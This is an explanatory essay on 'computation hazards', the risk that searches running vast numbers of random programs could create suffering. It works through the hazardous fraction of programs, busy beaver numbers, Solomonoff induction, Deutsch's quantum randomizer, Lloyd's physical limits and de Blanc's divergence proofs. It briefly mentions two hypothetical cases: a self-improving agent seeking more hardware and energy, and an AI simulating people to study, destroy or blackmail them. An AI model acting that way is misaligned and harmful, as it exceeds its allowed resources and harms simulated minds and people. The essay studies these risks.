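# The Share of Possible Algorithms That Would Cause Suffering, and the Risk of Running Programs at Random

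## Programs that could suffer and computations that run them by chance

Some computations run very many programs that nobody has looked at. A search may generate a billion candidate programs, run each one, keep the few that do something useful and delete the rest. If some possible programs would contain suffering while they run, roughly as a brain does when a person is in pain, such a search could cause suffering without anyone intending it or finding out. The risk depends largely on how common those programs are among all possible programs, which nobody knows.

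The question comes from Alex Altair's *Computation Hazards* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that collected ideas already circulating there. Altair defined a computation hazard as a large negative consequence that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation. He reasoned that large computations tend to run many different algorithms, so the larger the computation, the more likely it is to run a harmful one. No computer could run most possible algorithms, because there are far too many. But running an enormous number that amount to a random sample might be enough to include a harmful one, "depending on the fraction of algorithms that are computation hazards". Altair did not estimate that fraction.

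### Exhaustive, random and targeted computations

Altair sorted the worrying computations into those that run most algorithms and those that are particularly likely to run harmful ones. Altair included random sampling as a more feasible substitute for running most algorithms, but it should be a separate category because it is the only case in which the fraction of harmful algorithms determines whether harm occurs.

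Altair's main example of an exhaustive computation is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction that tests every possible program against the data. Another is a supercomputer benchmark that tries every strategy in a game with rules rich enough to encode any program, though a commenter who had written game programs replied that an ordinary chess or Go board is far too small for this. A computation that really did run every program would run all the harmful ones, however rare they were.

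The fraction also doesn't matter for targeted computations, because they don't choose programs at random. Suppose someone asks a powerful predictor what a certain engineer will do if offered a contract. Altair suggested that the easiest way to answer may be to simulate the engineer's mind, and a precise enough simulation would be a person, who might suffer and would stop existing once the answer came out. Even if programs that model minds were extremely rare among all programs, the predictor would still run one if that were the easiest way to answer the question. Ordinary questions can also call for modeling a person's thinking. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of reading the directions on a toaster oven, where it helps to model what the writer was trying to say.

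The random-sample computation falls between these. It runs many programs chosen without regard to whether they could suffer, like someone taking a handful of balls blindfolded from an urn in which a few are red. Someone who empties the urn gets every red ball, and someone who looks inside and picks by colour also gets one, but the chance that a blindfolded person gets one depends on the share of red balls and the size of the handful. The share corresponds to the hazardous fraction, *f*, which is the probability that a program drawn by some stated rule is hazardous. The size of the handful corresponds to the sample size, *N*, which is the number of programs the computation runs.

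Altair gave two examples of the blindfolded kind. The first is evolutionary programs, which run a population of random candidates, score the results, then copy and alter the best scorers to make the next population. Each candidate is run before anyone knows what sort of algorithm it is. This describes the first generation best, since later candidates have been shaped by selection and are no longer a blind sample. The second is Monte Carlo approximation, which replaces an impossibly long calculation with a random selection of its parts, much as a poll replaces a census. Where the full calculation would run every program up to some length, the approximation might run a billion of them picked at random.

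Monte Carlo methods can also be targeted, depending on what they sample. Arbital lists them among the methods that run many simulated versions of a system. If the system is a man called Fred, an AI might consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about him, and Arbital warns that hypotheses about an unhappy Fred might themselves suffer when run. The sampling is random, but every sample is a model of a person, so the share of suffering programs among programs in general is irrelevant to the risk.

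### Harm inside the computation

Altair's term covers both suffering within a running program and damage the program does to the outside world, two harms that have little in common. Such damage could occur if a large computation started a self-improving agent that sought more hardware and energy, or if a predictor had to choose among forecasts that come true only because people hear them. Commenters objected to grouping the two harms together, and Altair granted that the concept perhaps "doesn't carve reality at its joints".

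Here, a hazardous algorithm is a program that would contain suffering when run, regardless of what its output does or whether it has any. LessWrong's wiki entry on mind crime makes the same distinction when it notes that the catastrophe could occur without the AI affecting anything outside its box. A program that designs a weapon and feels nothing is dangerous but does not count toward the fraction. Similar terms can cause some confusion. According to the EA Forum (2020), Luke Muehlhauser had written of "metacomputational hazards" a few months before Altair's post. Economists use "moral hazard" for something unrelated, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost.

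### Where the worry came from

The older form of the worry is about targeted computations. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared predicting people to predicting planets. Astronomers deduced Neptune from oddities in the orbit of Uranus, which required calculating where Uranus ought to be from moment to moment, already a kind of simulation. An AI that wanted to predict people accurately would likewise have reason to model them in detail, and its best model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would output "yes" for much the same reason that the original person would say it. Because searching for the truth involves discarding many hypotheses, Yudkowsky feared that an AI would create trillions of hypotheses that are people, who die when the evidence goes against them. He proposed a nonperson predicate, a test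 that passes a program only if it is certainly not a person and otherwise returns "don't know".

One commenter on Altair's post traced the idea back further, to Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where a character's mind risks ending up in "a million million simulations of human nature". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied the usual name, "mind crime" or "mindcrime", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a summary written for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology, then quickly destroys them. An AI might also simulate minds for blackmail, or to make creatures outside unsure whether they are simulations themselves. A participant in the group doubted that mind crime belonged in Bostrom's list of malignant failures, since it does not stop actual humans from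 getting on with their lives. That is a reasonable objection to the list, but it also shows how easily people overlook this kind of harm when they judge a computation by its effects on themselves.

Mindcrime and hazardous algorithms overlap but are not the same. An AI commits mindcrime in the course of its thinking, whereas a random-sample computation needs only a supply of programs and a machine to run them. Mindcrime also includes wrongs other than suffering. In one case discussed on Arbital, an AI might create and erase large numbers of conscious subsystems that have no architecture for pleasure or pain, so they would die without having suffered. Conversely, a program that suffered as a mouse does would be a hazardous algorithm, though few would call it a person.

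### The assumption that a program can suffer

All of this assumes that some computations could suffer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, state the usual basis for this assumption, the substrate-independence thesis. It holds that any physical system with the right computational structures and processes can have experiences, so consciousness does not require neurons and could in principle occur in a silicon processor. They offer their propositions tentatively, and they cite the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, whose views they reject. The thesis remains contested. If it is false in a way that rules out consciousness in ordinary computers, *f* is zero for every program such computers can run.

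Another assumption, often unstated, is that running a program adds suffering to the world. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. Another commenter on Altair's post instead compared running a simulation to looking through a window. If every possible simulated life already exists somewhere in a wider multiverse, running a simulation would only let the operator observe one, and declining to run it would prevent no suffering. The number of programs run would then not matter morally.

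### Programs, machines and run times

A few ideas from computer science carry most of the argument about *f*.

A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. "Square the numbers from 1 to 100" is one, and Altair used it as an example of an algorithm that obviously contains no people. Theorists often work with a very simple kind of program, the Turing machine. It has a long tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of rules. The machine is always in one of a few labeled states, and the rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state the machine enters next. Here is a complete Turing machine with two states, which starts in state A on a tape of zeros.

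| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

This machine takes six steps, leaves four 1s on the tape and stops.

A program *halts* if it stops by itself. Changing "halt" in the table to "go to A" makes the machine run forever, because no rule tells it to stop. Other machines are much harder to judge. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state machine that goes through the even numbers above 2 and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether it halts therefore means deciding whether Goldbach's conjecture, formulated in 1742, is false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. So someone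 who runs programs at random has no general way to exclude the endless ones beforehand, and needs a run-time limit, *T*, which is the number of steps each program may take before the operator stops it.

The *busy beaver function* *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can take when started on a tape of zeros. The machine in the table is a champion because it reaches the maximum for two states, *S*(2) = 6. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. To prove the fifth, Blanchard and colleagues had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and they checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq.

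The sixth busy beaver value is unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound from June 2025 that can be described with three towers of exponents. The first is a tower of eight tens, ten to the power of ten to the power of ten and so on. The second contains as many tens as the value of the first, and the third contains as many tens as the value of the second. Some six-state machine runs for more steps than the value of the third tower and then stops. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes numbers on this scale as physically impossible to write out in standard notation. A tiny program can therefore require a computation larger than any real machine could finish, so a program's size is a poor guide to how much happens when it runs. This does not show that anything in the computation suffers, since most of the steps may be monotonous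 counting.

A *universal machine* is a machine or programming language that can run every program written for any other. A laptop approximates one when it plays 1980s console games through an emulator, which describes the old console so that the laptop can run its games. Because one universal machine can run every program, it is enough for sampling programs in general.

*Description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given thing. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, although the output is two million characters long. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record. Description length depends on the programming language, but changing languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of an emulator for one language written in the other.

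For suffering, the key quantity is the description length of the simplest program that suffers. Yudkowsky asked in 2008 whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can be sentient. Altair thought it intuitively clear that no eight-bit program could be a hazard, but a commenter replied that this was not at all clear. There is a wide range of possible lengths between eight bits and a human brain.

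*Solomonoff induction* puts these pieces together. To predict how a sequence will continue, it considers every program for a universal machine whose output begins with the data so far, and gives a program of *l* bits the weight 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, so that each extra bit halves the weight. As *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) sets it out, the probability of a string *x* on a machine *M* is the sum of these weights,

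*P*<sub>*M*</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>*s* ∈ *S*</sub> 2<sup>−*l*(*s*)</sup>,

where *S* here is the set of minimal inputs that make the machine produce *x*, and *l*(*s*) is the length of input *s*. Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A ten-bit program repeats "01" forever and predicts 0 next; a fifteen-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program outweighs the longer by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32 to 1, so the forecast is 0 with a probability of about 97 per cent.

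Nobody can carry this out with all programs instead of two, because some programs never halt and no general method identifies them all. One commenter corrected Altair on this point, noting that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so nobody could run it and only approximations to it could be hazards. Sampling is one way to approximate it. The weight 2<sup>−*l*</sup> is also the chance that fair coin tosses produce a particular program of *l* bits, so feeding random bits to a universal machine draws programs with these weights. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) generates training data for neural networks this way, using the output of a universal machine fed with random bits, along with variants of the procedure that a real computer can complete. This is a random-sample computation in the plain sense, since the bits are random and nothing in the procedure examines the programs before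 they run.

The value of *f* depends on how programs are chosen, and coin tosses are only one way to choose them. Half of the whole numbers are even if they are listed in order, but only a third are if the list has two odd numbers for every even one, though that list still reaches every number. The same problem arises with programs because there are infinitely many of them. Coin tosses heavily favour short programs, while an evolutionary search might start from candidates that are all a thousand instructions long. *f* has no value until someone specifies a sampling distribution, which is how likely each program is to be drawn.

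## How the fraction, the number of programs and the suffering in each make up the risk

The physicist David Deutsch described the smallest possible random-sample computation in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Someone takes a powerful computer, sets every bit of its memory to 0 or 1 with a quantum randomizer, and switches it on. Deutsch accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality, so every possible content of the memory exists in some branch. Some of those contents are programs for people, including people in every possible state of suffering and a few fairly accurate versions of the reader. Deutsch thought that computers of the time had too little memory to simulate a realistic environment but more than enough to simulate a person.

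Deutsch asked whether it is wrong to switch the machine on, and suggested three possible answers. Switching it on could be the worst crime ever committed, merely inadvisable because the branches that contain suffering have a tiny combined measure, or innocent and trivial.

*Measure* is the weight that quantum mechanics gives a branch, and it plays the part that probability plays in other theories. A memory of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible contents, and a fair randomizer gives each a measure of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. If a share *f* of the contents would cause suffering when run, the branches with suffering have a combined measure of *f*. In a world with only one branch, someone who filled an ordinary computer's memory by tossing coins would run a suffering program with probability *f*. So Deutsch's machine is a random-sample computation with a sample size of one. It sounds worse than the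 coin-tossing version because harm is certain to occur in some branch, while the coin tosses carry only a small chance of harm.

### Weighing branches by their measure

The usual reply to Deutsch is that choices in many worlds work as they do in one. An agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its measure and adds up the results, just as in an ordinary expected value calculation. Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, gives this reply a philosophical basis. In her view, someone who believes in many worlds isn't uncertain about what will happen, since every outcome will happen. She interprets the apparent probabilities as degrees of care, and holds that a rational agent cares about each future branch in proportion to its measure. Deutsch had tried to prove a rule of this kind from the axioms of decision theory. Greaves thinks that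 one of the axioms loses much of its appeal without uncertainty, and that believers in many worlds should accept the rule as more or less basic.

Her rule covers how an agent should weigh their own futures. Applying it to strangers inside a computer requires a further moral premise, since their suffering is no less vivid in a branch of low measure. Some philosophers would reject that premise. *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil* reports the view of Emily Qureshi-Hurst, a philosopher of religion, that some evils are so horrendous that no amount of good can outweigh them, and that a quantum multiverse makes the problem of evil worse even if the worlds containing such evils have low weight. On that view, the "worst crime" verdict could be right.

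But it is hard to reject the weighting for Deutsch's computer and keep it everywhere else. *Morality and Many Worlds*, an early mailing-list post, describes a driver who speeds down a residential street, hits nobody and feels relieved. In some branches a child ran out. Driving slowly only reduces the measure of those branches, so if measure didn't count there would be little reason to slow down. Leaving the computer off likewise reduces the measure of suffering but can't bring it to zero, because quantum fluctuations give a minute measure to almost any arrangement of matter, including suffering brains that nobody built. Having any reason to act in many worlds seems to require weighing outcomes by measure. That weighing leads to the "inadvisable" verdict, and how inadvisable it is to run the computer depends on *f*.

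*Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausual cooperation* starts from P. Almond's idea of bringing back the dead by deliberately using a quantum generator to create a random mind, and it names the needless suffering of imperfect copies as one of the problems. One suggested fix is a template that keeps the random minds human. This would prevent the stranger results, but it would also change the sampling distribution so that nearly every draw is a mind, which could make *f* far larger than it is for random bits.

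### Whether running a program adds suffering

One commenter on *Computation Hazards* held that running a program adds no suffering and is only a look through a window. If that is right, the expected value of running one is irrelevant. Another commenter there, Pentashagon, made the argument at greater length. Once someone specifies a Turing machine and its starting tape, the rules fix its state at every later step. If the machine simulates a being, everything the being feels is somewhere in that sequence, whether or not anyone computes it. On this view, running the machine only informs the operator, and the remaining danger is the harm its output might cause in the operator's world.

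Pentashagon's argument would apply equally to ordinary pain. If physics is computable, a future toothache is also a state in a sequence that the laws and starting conditions already fix, but nobody concludes that dentists can't prevent pain. Anyone who defends the window view needs a reason why running a program on a computer differs from letting events run their course in a body, and the argument doesn't include one.

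Philosophers have had a similar argument about David Lewis's modal realism, the doctrine that every possible world exists just as ours does. Robert Adams asked what could be wrong with bringing about evils, "since they will occur in some other possible world anyway". Lewis answered that the evils of other worlds are not ours. Max Cresswell, in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005), found that answer oddly egocentric and proposed that, roughly, a person ought to do something if, among the worlds open to them, one where they do it is better than any where they don't. This rule compares only the options open to the agent, so it gives the same result whether or not the other worlds are real. A programmer who can choose whether to run a program that would cause suffering ought to leave it alone, because the world where she does so is better.

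Cresswell's answer covers possible worlds in Lewis's sense, where "it happens in another world" means only that it could have happened. It doesn't cover distant regions of actual reality, and a multiverse where every computation really takes place seems more like those. He discusses a case by Mark Heller in which Roz can save a drowning child on Earth, Lisa can save one on a remote planet, and a pair of linked electrons ensures that exactly one of them will. Heller doubts that Roz has a clear duty to save hers, and Cresswell doesn't dispute this for such cases. But when Roz saves her child, another child drowns, whereas declining to run a program doesn't make anyone elsewhere run it. The rest of the multiverse stays the same, so there is one fewer instance of the suffering.

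That still leaves the question of whether one fewer instance matters. The commenter with the window asked whether the increase is a thousand times greater if a universe runs the same simulation a thousand times. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines software that can run the same human life, Alice's, repeatedly. The runs are deterministic, isolated, identical and unobserved. Kent asks whether *N* such lives are worth about *N* times as much as one or about the same as one, and treats this as a neglected problem in population ethics. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a forum post, gives the name Ignore-Copies to the view that copies make no difference, because the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined. Bostrom and Shulman, and a contributor to the discussion of *the quantum amplitude argument against ethics deduplication*, hold instead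 that duplicating the computation of an experience creates more of that experience.

According to the forum post on copying, Ignore-Copies is hard to combine with many worlds because it seriously undermines some of the most appealing ways to derive quantum probabilities there. It would be awkward to answer Deutsch by weighing branches and then dismiss the whole worry by refusing to count copies. The window idea has a similar problem. The commenter who proposed it also suggested that simple universes "exist more" than complicated ones, with each extra bit of description halving the amount. If existence comes in amounts, running a simulation might increase how much a universe exists, rather than only letting the operator look at it.

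Even if Ignore-Copies is right, it makes little difference to the amount of suffering counted when the programs that suffer are long, unless different programs happen to produce the same experience. Coin tosses produce any particular 20-bit program about once in a million draws, so a sample of 10<sup>12</sup> programs would include it roughly 950,000 times, and Ignore-Copies would count those runs as one. But a particular thousand-bit program will almost certainly never come up twice, so nearly every long program in the sample is different, and counting copies or ignoring them gives almost the same total.

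### The arithmetic of *N* and *f*

Each program drawn has a probability *f* of being hazardous, so a computation that draws *N* of them runs *N* × *f* hazardous programs on average. The chance of running at least one takes another step. A single draw is harmless with probability 1 − *f*. If the draws are independent, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and so

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

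which is very close to 1 − *e*<sup>−*Nf*</sup> when *f* is small. Suppose that one program in 10<sup>15</sup> is hazardous.

| Programs run (*N*) | Expected number of hazardous programs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 63% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | practically certain |

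The change happens around *f* = 1/*N*. Someone planning to run 10<sup>15</sup> programs doesn't need to know *f* precisely. If it is a hundred times smaller than 1/*N*, the computation will probably contain no suffering, and if it is a hundred times larger, the computation almost certainly will. (All this takes *f* as known. Uncertainty about *f* spreads the risk over a wider range.)

Ten is about 2<sup>3.3</sup>, so running ten times as many programs makes up for only 3.3 bits of rarity. If hazardous programs are rarer than someone assumed by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, the sample must be about 10<sup>30</sup> times larger to include the same expected number of them. One of the replies to Deutsch put the share of suffering programs at about 2 to the power of minus their complexity. If that is anywhere near right, a bigger computer does little to make up for their rarity.

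The two formulas give different results when the draws aren't independent. Suppose a computation runs 10<sup>12</sup> programs in batches, each consisting of a million copies of one random program. With *f* at one in 10<sup>15</sup>, the expected number of hazardous runs is still 0.001. But there are only a million separate draws, so the chance that any of them is hazardous falls to about one in a billion, and a hazardous program would run a million times. A search that keeps making near-copies of its candidates will cluster its runs in this way to some extent. An operator who looks only at the chance of any harm would consider the batches safer, even though the average amount of suffering is the same.

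### Physical limits on the number of programs

The laws of physics limit *N*. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed no more than about 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations since the big bang, on about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, leaving out gravity. The calculation starts from a theorem by Margolus and Levitin on how energy limits the rate at which a physical system can change from one distinct state to another. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/*πħ* operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

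Lloyd then applied the theorem to all the matter close enough for its light to have reached us. If matter has density *ρ* and the universe has age *t*, the volume is roughly *c*<sup>3</sup>*t*<sup>3</sup> and the energy in it roughly *ρc*<sup>2</sup> × *c*<sup>3</sup>*t*<sup>3</sup>. Dividing by *ħ* gives operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives the total:

operations ≈ *ρc*<sup>5</sup>*t*<sup>4</sup>/*ħ*.

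With a density of about 10<sup>−27</sup> kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10<sup>10</sup> years, this comes to around 10<sup>120</sup>, or 2<sup>399</sup>. Lloyd ignored factors of two and *π* throughout, which is reasonable for a number this large.

A program takes at least one operation to run, so *N* can't exceed 10<sup>120</sup> either. The actual limit is lower because a program that takes one operation can't do anything. If *f* is below 10<sup>−120</sup>, a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe, running since the big bang, would still probably never run a hazardous program. If each program runs for *T* steps, a total of *C* steps is enough for only *C*/*T* programs. Longer runs therefore mean fewer programs, but they also give each program more time to reach any part of it that suffers, so *f* can rise with *T*.

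Existing computers are far below these limits. Lloyd, writing around 2001, estimated that all man-made computers had performed no more than 10<sup>31</sup> operations in the previous two years, and about twice that in all of history. His deliberately generous estimate assumed a billion computers, each running at a billion clock cycles a second with a hundred thousand operations per cycle. If sampled programs took a million operations each, 10<sup>31</sup> operations would be enough to run 10<sup>25</sup> of them. Computers have done far more since then, but even a billionfold increase would raise the total only from about 2<sup>103</sup> operations to about 2<sup>133</sup>, a gain of 30 bits.

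One commenter on *Computation Hazards* made a cruder version of this argument to Altair. The commenter doubted that brute force could reach "10^1000 territory" even with the whole galaxy turned into computing hardware, and felt safe ignoring any ethical problem that arose only at 10<sup>10,000</sup>. Altair had said the order-of-magnitude calculation was difficult because he didn't know how much computing the solar system could support or how small a program with moral status could be. The commenter asked whether he had tried to estimate even the exponent. Altair agreed that the "runs most algorithms" category is unrealistic and said he had included it mostly for philosophical interest and completeness.

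Lloyd's figure of 10<sup>120</sup> supports the commenter here, since it is 880 orders of magnitude short of 10<sup>1000</sup>. But the concession covers only exhaustive computations. A random sample needs to reach only 1/*f* programs, which need not be a noticeable share of the total, and neither the commenter nor Altair had an estimate of *f*.

A brute-force search could run every Turing machine with seven states if it stopped each one after a limited number of steps. The commenter also said that such a search could never get that far, but this is true only if it must run every halting machine to its end, because the busy beaver champions take so long to halt. A seven-state, two-symbol machine has 14 entries in its table, each with 32 choices (two symbols to write, two directions, and seven states or a halt), so there are 32<sup>14</sup> = 2<sup>70</sup> machines, or about 10<sup>21</sup>.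 Lloyd's 10<sup>31</sup> operations would run every one of them for several billion steps if each step took one operation.

The commenter made a better point later in the same exchange, guessing that if small programs contain an accidental hazard, it will be in those that run for a very long time relative to their size, like a program that plays Conway's Game of Life until the board is empty. Practical approximations avoid those programs. If the guess is right, a run-time limit mainly stops the hazardous programs, so *f* could be far lower for a search with a short limit than for the same programs left to run.

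### The amount of suffering in each program

Counting hazardous programs treats them all alike, although one may hold a second of mild pain and another a whole world of sufferers. Let *s* be the average amount of suffering in a hazardous program, taking account of how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many beings it affects. The expected suffering in the whole computation is then

*N* × *f* × *s*.

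The average *s* can depend almost entirely on programs too rare to noticeably change *f*. Take one second of one being's pain as the unit. Suppose that one program in 10<sup>15</sup> contains a single unit, and that one in 10<sup>20</sup> contains a billion beings in pain for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10<sup>18</sup> units. In a sample of 10<sup>12</sup> programs, the brief pains contribute 0.001 units on average. The rarer programs contribute 10<sup>10</sup>, although the chance of running one of them is only one in a hundred million. Measuring *f* to four significant figures would not reveal these rarer programs, which account for almost all of the expected suffering.

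Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, apply similar reasoning to the future of civilization. They cite published estimates that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds and that humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Their fraction is a share of minds, whereas *f* is a share of programs, most of which may contain no mind. In both cases, we can learn little from a small share without knowing what it is a share of and how bad things are for those in it.

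*f* could also be large while *s* is minute. Another commenter on *Computation Hazards* doubted that sentience is all or nothing and thought it almost impossible for a system to have exactly none, though some algorithms would produce less of it in a thousand years than a person does in a microsecond. If suffering works like that, nearly every program might be hazardous in the strict sense, and *f* would be close to 1. It would then be useless as a warning, because the differences that matter would be in *s*. Altair replied that he doesn't care about simulating rocks, even if they have a sentience of 0.001. Using *f* on this view would require setting a threshold and counting only the programs above it.

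### When the expected suffering is infinite

The reply to Deutsch that said suffering programs become exponentially rarer also relied on a confident assumption about *s*, that nothing people care about gets worse fast enough to make up for the falling probability. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that if value has no upper limit, it does grow fast enough.

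De Blanc considers an agent facing an unknown environment, which he treats as a function that takes a whole number and returns another. The agent has tested a few inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results, each with a positive probability. The probabilities needn't be computable, but some computable function must give a positive lower bound for each of them, as the weights 2<sup>−*l*</sup> do in Solomonoff induction. The agent also has a utility function on outputs, whose absolute value must exceed some computable function that grows without limit. To evaluate an untested input *k*, the agent would multiply the utility of the output under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability and add the products. De Blanc proves that this sum doesn't converge, so the input has no expected utility.

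The proof uses a function related to the busy beaver function. List all programs in order, and let *B*(*x*) be the largest number that any of the programs up to number *x* returns when given *k*. De Blanc first shows that *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If *B* exceeded some computable function only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function *F* that is always larger than *B*. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows a program to use its own position in the list, so there is a program at some position *p* that returns *F*(*p*). But *B*(*p*) is the largest output of any program up to and including position *p*, so *B*(*p*) is at least *F*(*p*), which contradicts *F* always being larger than *B*.

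Next, for each position *j*, de Blanc uses the program that produced the record *B*(*j*) to build a hypothesis. This is an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and, on any new input, returns an output with a utility of at least *B*(*j*) in size. Because the construction is mechanical, a lower limit on the environment's probability can be computed from the program's position. The reciprocal of that limit is also computable, and *B* exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, the utility is larger in size than one divided by the probability, so the product of the two is at least 1 in size. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge to a finite value.

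Each extra bit in a program halves its probability, but the largest number a program can specify grows faster than any computable function of its length, so the lower probability doesn't offset the larger number.

The version of the result that applies to suffering is the one for utility with no lower limit. De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly. If utility is unbounded below in a way that a computation can detect, the expected utility of any policy is either minus infinity or undefined. If utility is also unbounded above, the expected utility is undefined.

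De Blanc's theorems are about an agent's beliefs, but the same construction works for a random-sample computation, which draws its programs from an actual source of random bits. This requires four conditions. At least one program must suffer. The sampling distribution must give every program a positive chance with a computable lower limit, as coin tosses do. Suffering must add up without limit, so that running a suffering program *m* times is at least *m* times as bad as running it once. There must also be no limit on time or memory. Any program that prints a number *m* and stops can then be combined with a routine that runs the suffering program *m* times. If the suffering program and the routine together take up 1,000 bits, the combined program is 2<sup>1,000</sup> times less likely than the number-printing program alone. This factor stays fixed as the number-printing programs get longer,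 and the largest *m* they can print eventually outgrows it. The expected suffering from a single draw is therefore infinite for any nonzero *f*, however small.

Programs that never halt also make the expected suffering infinite, and more directly. A short program that runs the sufferer in an endless loop has a positive chance of coming up, and it alone contains infinite suffering. Forbidding endless programs wouldn't help, according to de Blanc's argument, because the programs that halt are enough to make the expected suffering infinite.

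Each of these assumptions can be challenged. Someone who accepts Ignore-Copies can deny that the thousandth identical run adds anything, and the construction then needs an unlimited number of different sufferers. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution, though he also mentioned using an uncomputable one or a smaller set of hypotheses. But a bound on the badness of suffering has the unpleasant consequence that, once there are enough victims, another billion make almost no difference to the total badness.

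For a real computation, the run-time limit does the job without any change in values. A program stopped after *T* steps can have read at most a finite number of random bits, so there are only finitely many different things it can have done, and a finite list of finite amounts has a finite average. If a single step can contain at most *a* units of suffering, then one program can contain at most *aT*, and *N* programs are expected to contain at most

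*N* × *f* × *a* × *T*.

*N* × *T* is the total number of steps in the computation, so the expected suffering is at most *f* × *a* times that total, where *f* counts only programs that suffer within the limit. Rare programs that contain whole worlds can no longer contribute unlimited expected suffering, because the steps needed to run a world count toward the same total.

Lloyd's limit rules out de Blanc's infinite sum for a known machine, but the limit is a physical hypothesis, and an agent may be unsure whether it holds. If the agent gives any positive probability to a reality with unlimited computation, and the other assumptions hold there, the infinite sum is still part of the agent's expectation. Toby Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes a similar effect with the length of the future. Even if the chance of extinction each year is constant, uncertainty about how low it is can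 make the expected duration infinite.

Ord calculates with the infinities instead of avoiding them, using the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes many sizes of infinity. Each hyperreal can be written as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and *ω* is the one written 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, so it equals *ω*. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2*ω*, whereas in standard mathematics both sums are just infinity. Many gambles with infinite expected value then have definite values that can be compared. Switching on an unlimited sampler with a probability of one in a thousand is a thousandth as bad as switching it on for certain. With ordinary infinities the two are equally bad, so there would be no point in reducing the chance.

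The method has drawbacks, which Ord lists. The values of some sums depend on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. The order of addition also matters. The St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, is worth *ω* if one adds it up toss by toss, but only about the logarithm of *ω* if one goes through the possible payoffs one unit at a time. For random programs, nobody could work out the running totals in general, because that would require knowing which programs halt.

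Under Ord's theory, a program that suffers at a constant rate for ever adds more to the risk than all the halting programs together, including the ones that de Blanc's proof relies on. A gamble whose payoffs are all finite has an expected value that is at most what Ord calls a lesser infinity, which is smaller than any ordinary multiple of *ω*, so any real chance of a payoff of *ω* outweighs it. A loop that feels one unit of pain per step for ever, and that comes up with probability *p*, contributes *pω*. If the operator stops every program after *T* steps, the same loop contributes *pT*.

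## Whether there is one fraction: results from computability theory

There are infinitely many programs, so *f* has no value without a rule for drawing them. In the arithmetic so far, *f* was a fixed but unknown number.

The usual approach is to list all programs in some order and find the share with a certain property among the first thousand, the first million and so on. If the shares approach a value, that value is the property's *density*. Nobody has done this for suffering, which has no agreed test, but mathematicians have done it for halting. Like suffering, halting depends on what happens when a program runs, but it has an exact definition, so any difficulty in finding its share can't be due to vagueness about minds.

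### Machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, counted Turing machines by number of states, using machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. Each of the 2*n* table entries for an *n*-state machine has 4(*n* + 1) possible values, so there are (4(*n* + 1))<sup>2*n*</sup> such machines, which matches the earlier count of 32<sup>14</sup> for seven states.

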